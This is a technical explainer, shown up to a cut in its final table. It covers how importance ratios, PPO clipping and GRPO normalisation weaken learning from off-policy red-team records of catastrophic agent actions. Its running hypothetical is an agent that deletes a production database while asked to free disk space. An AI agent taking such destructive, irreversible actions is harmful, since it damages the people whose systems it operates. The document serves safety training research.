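# Importance Ratios, PPO Clipping and the Lost Signal from Off-Policy Negative Examples

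## Learning from actions the current policy almost never takes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers have used it on games and robots, and developers now use it to train language models that operate software. An agent usually learns from its own attempts, but it can also learn from records of another system's actions. Such records are the natural way to teach an agent about a disaster without letting it cause one.

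An agent trained with standard algorithms learns almost nothing from a record of a catastrophic action if it already gives that action a very low probability. The algorithms multiply each recorded example by an importance ratio, which corrects for the difference between the agent and whatever produced the record, and in this case the ratio is close to zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a very common algorithm for training language models, can remove even the small effect that remains. Dropping the correction lets the agent learn from the example, but may make training unstable.

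### The policy gradient

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to every available action in each state, or situation the agent faces. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. π(a) is the probability of action a in a particular state under the current policy, the one being trained.

Training aims to raise J, the average total reward of an episode. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a tutorial on the subject, derives the update in a few steps. J is a sum over all possible episodes of the episode's probability P times its total reward R, and only P depends on the policy's parameters. Because the derivative of log x is 1/x, the gradient of P equals P∇log P. With that substitution the gradient of the whole sum becomes an average over episodes that the policy itself generates, which a trainer can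 estimate by running the agent. Log P is a sum too, with terms for the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. The environment's terms do not depend on the parameters, so they drop out:

∇J = average, over episodes from π, of Σ R ∇log π(a)

The total reward is a crude score for any single action in the episode. Fortunately ∇log π(a) averages to zero over the policy's own actions, since the probabilities must always sum to one, and so a trainer can subtract from R any number that depends only on the state without altering the average. The usual choice is the reward that the policy collects on average from that state onwards. After the subtraction each action has an advantage, A: how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average in that state. The estimate is also less noisy. One sampled action now contributes

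A ∇log π(a)

and a step in this direction makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A negative example is an example with a negative advantage.

The factor ∇log π(a) does not shrink when the action is rare. A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The derivative of log π(a) with respect to the action's own logit is 1 − π(a). For an action with probability one in a million, this is 0.999999, just below its upper limit of 1. If an agent learns nothing from a rare catastrophe, either the example never appeared in its training data or another factor multiplying ∇log π(a) made the update negligible.

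The formula also requires that the actions come from the current policy. OpenAI warns that after a single step on a batch, the loss is no longer connected to performance. A trainer can drive it towards minus infinity while the agent gets worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, likewise report that repeated steps on the same episodes often produce destructively large changes to the policy.

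### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them. An agent learning on-policy learns only about the policy it is executing (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*). This restriction is awkward when some actions are catastrophic. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent, one that does not build a predictive model of its surroundings, will not learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

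If the policy takes an action with probability one in a million at each opportunity, the action has about a 1% chance of appearing at all in ten thousand opportunities. If it doesn't appear, the batch contains no term A∇log π(a) for it. Its probability may still change, because probabilities sum to one and because a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, but nothing in the data directs that change away from the catastrophic action.

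Some methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), need more than one sample. GRPO is related to PPO and popular for language models. It has the model attempt the same task several times and computes each attempt's advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes how the advantages are close to zero and the gradient vanishes when every attempt earns the same reward. A group of attempts that all finish the job safely therefore gives no information about the unsafe alternative.

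An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe can unlearn this in the same way. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Pong with a policy-gradient algorithm and defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A human overseer, and later a classifier that imitated the human, blocked every attempt and penalized the agent. Even after the agent had mastered the game, it attempted the catastrophe about 0.012 times per episode. When the researchers froze its parameters, the rate fell to 0.003, which they took as strong evidence of forgetting. The probability of the catastrophic action kept fluctuating between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

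Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same pattern in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. Even with large penalties, training no longer discouraged the bad episodes once they had left the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the network trains. Keeping every episode and sampling evenly is not enough either, because catastrophes become a vanishing share of the buffer as the agent improves. Their remedy was a separate "fear model", a classifier that predicts imminent catastrophe and draws half of each training batch from its own store of dangerous states. The experiments used small games and old algorithms, but the cause they identify is fairly general, since an agent that behaves better collects fewer examples of what it should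 avoid.

So a trainer who wants the lesson to last has to save bad examples or get them from elsewhere, such as an older version of the model, a different model, or a red team (people whose job is to provoke failures). All such data are off-policy, and whatever produced them is called the behaviour policy, written μ.

Data can also become off-policy by accident. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) describes systems that generate text and train on it in parallel, so the model being trained can be several updates ahead of the copy that wrote the text. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* documents a subtler case, in which the generation and training software assign significantly different probabilities to the same token despite using identical weights. These mismatches are usually smaller than those from deliberately training on a red team's transcripts, where the two policies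 may assign completely different probabilities to the one action that matters.

### The importance ratio and the PPO ratio

The importance ratio, ρ, is the current policy's probability for an action divided by the behaviour policy's:

ρ = π(a) / μ(a)

The importance ratio ρ = π(a)/μ(a) reweights data collected under another policy μ so that averages match those under the current policy π. An action appears in the data with frequency μ(a), so multiplying its contribution by ρ gives it a total weight of π(a), the same as in on-policy data. The update for one example becomes ρA∇log π(a). This works only for actions where μ(a) is above zero, because reweighting can't restore an action that the data never contain.

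Degris and colleagues built an off-policy learner on this update and acknowledged its omissions. The ratio corrects for the behaviour policy's choice of action in each state, but not for how often that policy visited each state. Their derivation also drops a term for how changing the policy affects the value of later actions.

The importance ratio for a sequence of actions is the product of the ratios for the individual actions. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), from the documentation of an open-source training library, shows that the environment's response probabilities cancel because they are the same under either policy.

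PPO uses a ratio that looks almost identical:

r = π(a) / π_old(a)

Here π_old(a) is whatever probability the trainer stored as the denominator. In the version that Schulman and colleagues published, the agent gathers a batch under π_old and then makes several passes over it, updating the policy as it goes, so r starts at 1 and drifts as the policy changes. PPO clips r, so an example's gradient becomes zero once r has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. Since π_old also gathered the data, it is the behaviour policy, and r equals ρ.

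The ratios r and ρ differ when the data are older than π_old or come from another source. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) observes that π_old serves two independent purposes in PPO. One is to correct for where the data came from, which requires the behaviour policy μ in the denominator. The other is to limit how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. The paper proposes a "decoupled" form of PPO, which measures r against a recent policy, π_old, and multiplies the result by a separate weight, π_old(a)/μ(a). The product is π(a)/μ(a), which is ρ.

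To test the idea, they trained agents on 16 video games and delayed the use of each batch of data by a fixed number of iterations. When a recent policy was the only denominator, even a small delay made training highly unstable. When the behaviour policy was used in both roles, small delays slowed learning unnecessarily. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 steps of play. This is good evidence for keeping the two ratios separate, although data a few iterations old are much closer to the current policy than a red team's transcript would be.

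In practice, a trainer cannot always compute both corrections. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in parallel systems the model version needed for the intermediate probability is often no longer available when an example reaches the trainer, and that substitutes mix the two corrections. Notation also differs between papers. Guan and colleagues use r for the full ratio π/μ, whereas Li uses ρ for π_old/μ in the decoupled setting.

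### A deleted database

For example, an agent asked to free disk space on a server could issue a 40-token command that deletes a production database. Tool-using agents routinely run this kind of risk. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, which proposes a training method for them, notes that one misstep, such as accessing the wrong file, can cause irreversible harm.

A red team has recorded the deletion, and the trainer wants the agent to learn from the record. One token in the command decides the matter, say the one that names the production database and not a folder of temporary files. The behaviour policy gave that token probability 0.5. The current policy gives it 0.000001. The other 39 tokens have equal probability under both. For the deciding token, then,

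ρ = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

and since the remaining 39 ratios are all 1, the ratio for the whole command is also 0.000002. The advantage is −1.

For the same command and the same two policies, r depends on which probability the trainer uses as π_old. If the trainer stored the red team's probability of 0.5, r is also 0.000002. If it recomputed π_old with the current model just before the update, r is exactly 1, and the example looks as though the agent had produced it.

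To compare methods it helps to have one number that means the same thing in all of them. The gradient coefficient is the number that multiplies A∇log π(a) for one example. In plain on-policy training it is 1. With exact importance weights it is ρ. In PPO it is r while clipping is inactive, because the gradient of π(a)/π_old(a) is r∇log π(a), and zero when clipping is active; Guan and colleagues write PPO's gradient in this way, as a mask of 0 or 1 times r times A∇log π(a). The coefficient is not the size of the resulting change in the model, which also depends on the learning rate and on the other examples in the batch. For the deciding token, at the first update, the values are these:

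| Method | Gradient coefficient | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No importance weight | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance weight | ρ | 0.000002 |
| PPO, with the red team's probability as π_old | r, or 0 under clipping | 0 |
| PPO, with the current model's probability as π_old and no further weight | r, or 0 under clipping | 1 |
| Decoupled PPO, with the current model's probability as π_old | (π_old/μ) × r, or 0 under clipping | 0.000002 |

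The same record of a disaster can therefore affect training in three different ways. With exact importance weights, the gradient is so small that it would take 500,000 copies of the example to match one at full weight. An action already at one in a million may not need more suppression, but if it does, this update provides very little. PPO with the red team's probability in the denominator gives no gradient on the deciding token. With a coefficient of 1, the gradient keeps its full size, and training can become unstable because log π(a) has no lower limit. Each further pass over the example can keep pushing it down long after the action has stopped being a practical risk.

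## How exact importance weights shrink a negative example

The importance ratio of 0.000002 in the database example is the intended result of the weighting. The agent's own attempts would almost never include the deletion, so the weighting makes the recorded deletions count for as little as they would in those attempts.

### Why the two gradients are equal

Weighting an action by ρ cancels the behaviour policy's probability:

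μ(a) ρ = μ(a) × π(a) / μ(a) = π(a)

Averaging the weighted update over everything the behaviour policy might do in a state therefore gives

Σ μ(a) ρ A ∇log π(a) = Σ π(a) A ∇log π(a)

where both sums run over the available actions. The right-hand side is the average update from on-policy data. Degris and colleagues make the same argument in reverse. They start from the on-policy sum, then multiply and divide each term by the behaviour policy's probability.

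In a million samples from the red team's policy, the token that names the production database appears about 500,000 times, each with a weight of 0.000002, for a total weight of 1. In a million samples from the current policy, it appears about once, with a weight of 1. The red team's extra examples therefore don't increase the average training signal.

This shrinkage happens before any clipping, so turning off PPO's clipping would not remove it. It is also correct for maximizing J, the average reward. If the deletion earns −1 and everything else earns 0, eliminating deletions would raise J by only one millionth of a point per attempt. A stronger push against the deletion would follow the gradient of a different objective.

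A developer may well want a different objective. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce about one harmful output a day if it answers a million queries daily. If losing one database a day is unacceptable, a penalty of −1 is probably too mild.

### The gradient on a single logit

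For a softmax policy the size of the effect has a simple formula. Let z(a) be the logit of action a. A small increase in z(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each of these changes by the action's reward R and adding them up gives

∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) (R(a) − V)

where V is the policy's average reward in that state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use this formula to work out how fast such a policy can learn.

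In the example, π(a) is 0.000001, R(a) is −1 and V is −0.000001, so the gradient with respect to the action's logit is about minus one millionth. For this logit, ∇log π(a) is close to 1. The gradient is small because averaging over the policy's actions multiplies this action's term by π(a). With on-policy data, this factor arises because the action is rarely sampled, and with weighted off-policy data, it arises because ρ is small.

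At a learning rate of 1, and with a separate logit for every action, halving the deletion's probability would take between 500,000 and a million steps, depending on how the policy spreads the rest of its probability. The next halving would take twice as long, because the gradient has halved too. This agrees with Mei and colleagues' general proof that the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that this update cannot achieve a faster rate. They assumed exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the slow rate.

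The same formula applies to rare good actions, where a weak signal matters more because the policy is missing out on a lot of reward. In one of their examples, three actions earn 5, 4 and 4, and the policy takes the best one with a tiny probability, 2ε. The whole gradient is then at most 3ε, although switching to the best action would gain more than half a point. A rare bad action gives an equally weak signal, but it also does little harm, at least as the reward function measures it.

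When there are many states, the formula is also multiplied by how often the policy reaches the state. If only one task in a thousand gives the agent access to the production database, the on-policy gradient shrinks by roughly another factor of a thousand. A per-action ratio doesn't correct for how often states occur, as Degris and colleagues acknowledged, so a red team that starts every episode with access to the production database avoids this second reduction. Leaving out the correction is technically an error, but here it preserves some of the signal.

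*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves a more general version for language models. The size of the expected gradient for an input is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when almost all the model's outputs earn the same reward, good or bad. For the deletion, the standard deviation is only 0.001.

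Adam, the usual optimizer, does not compensate for such an input's small gradient, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the input's contribution remains negligible next to the others. Razin and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding the model for varied output, and found all three inadequate. Their experiments used inputs on which the model did uniformly badly, which is the opposite of an agent that is almost always safe, but the theorem covers both cases.

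### What rare-event sampling buys

If the average gradient stays the same, the benefit of the red team's data has to lie elsewhere, and it lies in the noise. For the gradient on the deciding token's logit, the two sources of data compare as follows:

| | Samples from the current policy | Weighted samples from the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample contains the deletion | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
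| Contribution when it does | −1 | −0.000002 |
| Average contribution per sample | −0.000001 | −0.000001 |
| Standard deviation per sample | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Samples needed for a 10% standard error | 100 million | 100 |

The red team's data cut the variance by a factor of a million, and a hundred records estimate this part of the gradient as well as a hundred million of the agent's own attempts. (For actions that the agent takes often and the red team seldom, the ratio is large and the noise can grow instead.)

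Research on rare events has long used this trick. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied disasters that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken link in a computer network. They assumed a simulator that lets the trainer make these events more likely, and they weighted each rare event by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. Their algorithm also adjusts the simulated probability as it learns, so that rare events appear in proportion to their share of the total value.

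In one experiment, an agent built and maintained a telecommunications network between ten cities. Each link naturally failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm settled on sampling failures at a rate equivalent to one every 54 days, and its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly. The standard method, which sampled failures at their natural rate, gave noisy estimates for much longer but eventually reached the same value, as the identity predicts.

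Frank and colleagues only evaluated a fixed policy. Ciosek and Whiteson, in *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, extended the idea to policy gradients. One of their examples of a rare event is an unusual wind that can crash a helicopter. Their method alternates between updating the policy with importance weights and adjusting the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of the policy's gradient. It can learn which conditions matter, and the weights keep the gradient unbiased. It did substantially better than an ordinary policy gradient on three versions of a task in which a car must climb a hill, and on a simulated robot arm. A later method, *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018), instead picks the conditions that should make the next policy update improve the agent most.

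These results apply only partly to the deleted database. Training the pilot doesn't change the probability of a gust of wind, so the weight on a recorded gust stays constant. But the probability of the deletion depends on the agent's policy, and the weight on a recorded deletion keeps shrinking as the agent improves and becomes less likely to repeat it.

Angell and colleagues come closer, because they study rare harmful outputs from a language model. They steer the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and reweight the samples to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful output. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. Such outputs are common enough to matter, since Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests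 when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they drew 10,000 samples per request.

Exact weights are therefore very useful for measuring a risk. But a trainer who used the same weights to train against the harmful outputs would get a precise estimate of a tiny gradient.

### Offsetting a small ratio with a large cost

The rare events in these studies gave the agent something substantial to learn because they had large effects on reward. In one test, Frank and colleagues gave the rare event a probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 10,000 (10 divided by that probability), while ordinary rewards averaged about 1. The rare event therefore contributed 10 to the average reward.

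A trainer can treat the deletion the same way. Let the deletion cost C, so that its reward is −C. With C at one million,

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

and the gradient on the token's logit is about −1 instead of minus one millionth. Each red-team record now contributes about −2, since ρ is 0.000002 and the advantage is about −1,000,000. The weights are still exact, and the gradient is still the on-policy gradient. Only the objective has changed, and it now counts a deleted database as a million times worse than before.

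Under this scheme, C also roughly determines how far training lowers the deletion's probability. The gradient on the logit is about −C times that probability. If C is one million and the probability falls to one in a hundred million, the gradient falls to −0.01, and other examples in the batch will probably outweigh it.

The large penalty is usable only with the red team's data. With on-policy sampling, the agent would see no deletion for about a million attempts and then receive a single contribution of −1,000,000. The average per sample is −1, but the standard deviation is about 1,000, compared with about 1 when using the red team's data. Ciosek and Whiteson raise the related problem that the best learning rate depends on the scale of the rewards, and rare disasters have rewards on a different scale. They considered it essential to adapt the learning rate separately for each feature of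 the policy.

Large penalties can slow learning even in simple problems. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible. In one toy problem, every step gives a reward of −1 and the unsafe state is closer than the goal. With a penalty of 1 for entering the unsafe state, the best policy goes there, and with a penalty above 2 it goes to the goal. The necessary penalty grows with how long an episode can last and how much the outcome depends on chance rather than the agent. In a grid world with lava, where the agent randomly slipped a quarter of the time, larger penalties made learning take longer. The penalties there only went up to 5, so the experiment is weak evidence about a penalty of a million, beyond suggesting that it would also slow learning.

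If the agent relapses and the deletion's probability climbs back to 1%, ρ rises to 0.02 and each record contributes about −20,000. A strong update is desirable then, but one that large could outweigh everything else the agent is learning.

### How group normalisation erases the cost

GRPO makes the size of the penalty irrelevant, because of the formula it uses to compare an attempt with its group:

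A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose a trainer puts the recorded deletion in a group with seven safe attempts. The deletion earns −C and the others earn 0. The mean is −C/8, so the deletion lies 7C/8 below it. The variance is

(1/8) × [(7C/8)² + 7 × (C/8)²] = 7C²/64

and its square root is √7 C/8. Dividing one by the other, C cancels:

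A = −(7C/8) / (√7 C/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

Each of the safe attempts gets 1/√7, or about 0.38. The deletion gets −2.65 whether its penalty C is a million points or a thousandth of a point. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that when one of N rewards is low and the rest are equal, the low one always gets −√(N − 1). Some software calculates the standard deviation with N − 1 in place of N. For eight attempts, the magnitude is then 2.47, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates for a single outlying reward, and it doesn't depend on C either.

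With the importance weight applied, the record contributes −2.65 × 0.000002, or −0.0000053. The million-fold cost has disappeared and the small ratio has not.

Under GRPO, a huge penalty for the deletion drastically weakens what the model learns from the other attempts. Suppose some of the seven safe attempts succeeded at the task, earning 1, and others failed, earning 0. With C at a million, the group's standard deviation is about 330,000, so the difference in advantage between success and failure shrinks to 0.000003. The model then learns almost nothing about how to succeed at the task, and the signal against the deletion is no stronger.

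### Removing the division

The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, as part of a method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They were training models on mathematics, where catastrophes were not a concern, and objected that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

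Without the division the deletion's advantage is −7C/8. The factor 7/8 is harmless. It arises because the deletion's own reward is part of the mean, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other attempts, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The division is the step that changes the objective. For the recorded deletion, the two versions compare as follows:

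| Cost C | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage × ρ | Advantage without division | Advantage without division × ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −0.0000053 | −0.875 | −0.00000175 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | −0.0000053 | −875 | −0.00175 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.65 | −0.0000053 | −875,000 | −1.75 |

In the first row, where the penalty for the deletion is only 1, the division makes the deletion's advantage about three times larger. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same factor for right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight. The division strengthens the signal from a lone bad example if the penalty is less than about 3, and weakens it if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 1, removing the division without also raising the penalty therefore weakens the signal.

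One alternative is to divide every advantage by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. *ViRA* points out that this preserves the ratio between any two advantages, so a deletion can still count a million times more than a failed task. But the large penalty inflates the standard deviation. In a batch of 1,024 attempts with one deletion penalized at a million, every advantage shrinks by a factor of about 29,000, and the agent learns almost nothing about its ordinary tasks from that batch.

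The trainer can also normalise the task reward and the safety cost separately, then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues recommend this order in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). If the trainer adds reward and cost together first, both share one divisor, so changing the weight on one safety rule also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other rule. Normalising them separately preserves the chosen weights. In a grid world with lava, an autonomous driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their method kept to its constraints better and did at least as well on the task. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separation to train robots.

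Separate normalisation protects the balance between safety and reward, but the version Girgis and colleagues use can't make up for a ratio of 0.000002. Their weights add up to 1, so in a group of eight the cost part of a lone deletion's advantage can't exceed 2.65 in size. The weight on a safety rule also rises only while the agent breaks the rule more often than a chosen threshold, which was 1% in the grid world. An agent that deletes a database once in a million attempts is far below such a threshold, so the weight would fall.

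That leaves large raw costs, which make mistakes in assigning rewards much more harmful. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless, common command for the deletion and scores it −1,000,000. The agent takes this command about as often as the behaviour policy does, so the ratio is about 1 and doesn't shrink the error. One false alarm then pushes the agent away from a useful action as strongly as 500,000 correct records push it away from the real deletion. In a group of eight, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have limited the false alarm's advantage to −2.65.

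## How PPO clipping removes the gradient that is left

With exact importance weights, a penalty of a million points offsets a ratio r of 0.000002, because their product is about −2. But PPO's clipping can set the gradient coefficient to exactly zero, and then no penalty, however large, produces a gradient. Whether clipping does this depends on the sign of the advantage, the size of r, and the probability that the trainer stored as the denominator of r.

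### The clipped objective

For each action, PPO maximizes

L = min( rA, clip(r) × A )

where clip(r) equals r as long as r lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two limits. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The term rA is the ordinary importance-weighted objective. Since L is the smaller of the two terms, it never exceeds rA, and so it is a pessimistic estimate of how much the policy has improved.

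Inside the range the two terms are equal and the gradient coefficient is r. Outside it there are four cases:

| Advantage A | Ratio r | rA | clip(r) × A | L | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

When a good action has already become 50% more likely, L stays at 1.2 even if r rises further. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the example stops affecting the update. The same happens when a bad action has already become half as likely, except that L stays at −0.8. If an action has moved the wrong way, with a good one becoming less likely or a bad one more likely, L equals rA and the gradient remains. For a bad action, the coefficient has no upper limit as r grows, although a later variant called dual-clip PPO adds one.

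Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that without the minimum, the gradient would vanish in all four cases, and an action whose probability had moved the wrong way could not recover. They tried this version and it performed extremely badly.

The importance ratio therefore scales the gradient and also determines whether clipping sets it to zero, as *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) explains.

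### The deleted database under clipping

Suppose the trainer stored the red team's probability of 0.5 for the token that names the production database. Then r is 0.000002, A is −1, and the two terms are

rA = −0.000002

clip(r) × A = 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8

The smaller is −0.8. It doesn't change when the model's parameters change slightly, so the gradient is exactly zero.

Raising the penalty for a deletion to a million points changes the terms to −2 and −800,000. The minimum is now −800,000, which is still a constant, so its gradient is zero. A larger penalty worked with exact importance weights, but it has no effect on the gradient here.

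A wider clip range doesn't help much either. To keep r = 0.000002 inside the range, ε would have to be at least 0.999998, and the coefficient would then be 0.000002, the same as with exact weights. The popular Clip-Higher modification raises the upper limit, typically to 1.28, but leaves the lower one at 0.8. It was designed for good actions and doesn't change the gradient from the deletion.

The problem is also hard to spot in training logs. Trainers usually minimize −L, so the deciding token adds 0.8 to the loss, nearly as much as a token that has its full gradient. Hilton and colleagues recommend monitoring the fraction of ratios that PPO clips. In their experience, a fraction far above 10% with one pass over the data, or 20% with several, often means the learning rate is too high. But a few red-team tokens in a batch of a hundred thousand would barely change this fraction, even if PPO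 clipped them all.

### Clipping assumes that r starts at 1

Schulman and colleagues designed clipping for data that the policy had just produced. Every ratio starts at 1, where L and the ordinary objective have the same gradient, so each example affects the policy at least once. r leaves the range only after some updates, and clipping then removes the gradient that would push it further.

The experiments in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" support clipping. They covered seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

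The ratio for the recorded deletion is outside the clipping range from the start. A ratio of 0.000002 could mean that training has already cut the token's probability from 0.5 to one in a million, and then it would make sense to stop. It could also mean that this model never gave the token a higher probability. PPO treats both cases the same way, so in the second it discards the example before the model has learned anything from it.

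Clipping can slow down learning from bad examples even when they come from the model itself. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan et al., 2025), a report on training a model for mathematics and programming, argues that once r falls below 0.8, the model has to produce similar bad attempts again before it can correct itself further. This only delays learning from common mistakes, because the next batch will contain more of them. But if a mistake is rare, such as an agent deleting a database once in a million attempts, the model will probably not produce another example to learn from.

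This clipping is routine in language model training. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a GRPO run on a four-billion-parameter model after 50 training steps. It collected the tokens that PPO's rule had clipped, at ratios above 1.28 in good answers and below 0.8 in bad ones. The tokens clipped most often in good answers included digits, mathematical symbols and ordinary words such as "Since", "Wait" and "Instead".

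### The choice of denominator

The zero gradient depends on the stored probability. The same record of the deletion, with the same model, gives three different values of r:

| Stored denominator | r at the first update | Coefficient with clipping | Coefficient without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's probability, 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| The current model's probability, recomputed before the update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
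| The constant 1 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 |

In training software, this choice may depend on a setting that seems to be about efficiency. In the verl library, which Li documents, "bypass mode" uses the probabilities recorded during generation to avoid running the text through the training model again before the update. This mode uses the clipped loss by default, so a recorded deletion that enters training this way gets no gradient on the deciding token.

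With a recomputed denominator, r is 1 and the example has its full gradient. If the trainer adds no other weight, the average update in this state becomes

Σ μ(a) A ∇log π(a)

which treats the deletion as though the agent chose it half the time. The push against it is 500,000 times larger than with exact weights. A guide from the developers of verl calls this approach mathematically incorrect whenever the policy that generated the text differs from the one that supplied the denominator, and blames it for collapses in language-model training. It is indeed the wrong way to estimate the gradient of the agent's average reward. For the deletion, however, the error is what preserves the signal.

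The third option, a constant denominator of 1, comes from work on good examples. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics with groups of eight solutions, seven of its own and one by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. They set the stronger model's probabilities to 1, which let them use existing datasets without computing the real values. The ratio r is then π(a), which can't exceed 1, so PPO would never clip a good example but would clip a bad one whenever the current model gave the token a probability below 0.8. Yan and colleagues left out clipping for the borrowed solutions because it would be unbalanced.

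Without clipping, the deletion's coefficient is 0.000001, which is still negligible. Yan and colleagues had the same problem with good examples, because their model tended not to learn from tokens to which it gave low probability. They replaced r with r/(r + 0.1), which gives these tokens more weight. This would raise the deletion's coefficient about tenfold, to 0.00001, which is still far too low to matter.

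### When the behaviour probability is unknown

Often there is no correct probability to store. A person who writes a dangerous command by hand doesn't assign a probability to each token. Text from another model may come without probabilities. Even if they are available, the two models may divide the text into different tokens, so the probabilities can't be compared token by token. Yan and colleagues give this as another reason for using the constant 1.

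Edited transcripts are more treacherous. Suppose a red team takes a harmless command and replaces the name of a temporary folder with that of the production database. The stored probability belongs to the old name, and every later token now follows a different text. The trainer could ask the original model how likely the new name was, but the answer has nothing to do with how often the name appears in the edited data. If that model gave it a probability of one in a hundred million, r would be

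0.000001 / 0.00000001 = 100

and PPO does not clip a bad action with a large ratio. The example would go from having no gradient to having a coefficient of 100.

Selection also changes the behaviour policy. If a red team makes many attempts and saves only those that end in a deletion, the deciding token appears in every saved record, so its frequency in the data is 1, although the model chose it only half the time. Li lists filtered data among the cases that need a correction. The constant 1 is a roughly accurate behaviour probability here, but with clipping it still gives a zero gradient.

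The probability can also be missing when an earlier version of the agent wrote the text. Guan and colleagues describe three ways to recover it exactly. A trainer can save snapshots of past versions, run a separate model that calculates the old probabilities, or pause generation before each update to calculate them while the old version is still loaded. All three require extra memory, hardware or time, and none applies to a command that a person wrote.

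A substitute that takes less compute is a denominator between the behaviour policy's probability and the current one. Guan and colleagues prove that the two usual kinds of average only shift the clipping limits on the full ratio π(a)/μ(a). With an ordinary weighted average, giving the red team's probability a weight of just one in a million lowers the bottom limit from 0.8 to about 0.000004. The deletion's ratio of 0.000002 is still below that limit, so PPO clips the example. The denominator in this case is about 0.0000015, which makes r about 0.67. If the trainer averages the logarithms instead, r falls below 0.8 once the weight on the red team's value exceeds about 1.7%. So although the current probability alone would give the full gradient, a compromise between the two will usually give none.

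### Repeated batches

If the trainer recomputes the denominator for each batch, clipping limits how much a token's probability can fall per batch. At the start of a batch, r is 1 and the push against the deletion has its full strength. The token's probability falls as the trainer makes several passes over the batch, and once it has fallen by 20%, clipping removes the example's gradient. The trainer then recomputes the denominator with the updated model for the next batch, which resets the ratio to 1 and lets the probability fall by another 20%.

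If the record appears in every batch and each batch uses its full allowance, the probability after n batches is 0.000001 × 0.8ⁿ:

| Batches | Remaining fraction of the probability | Probability of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
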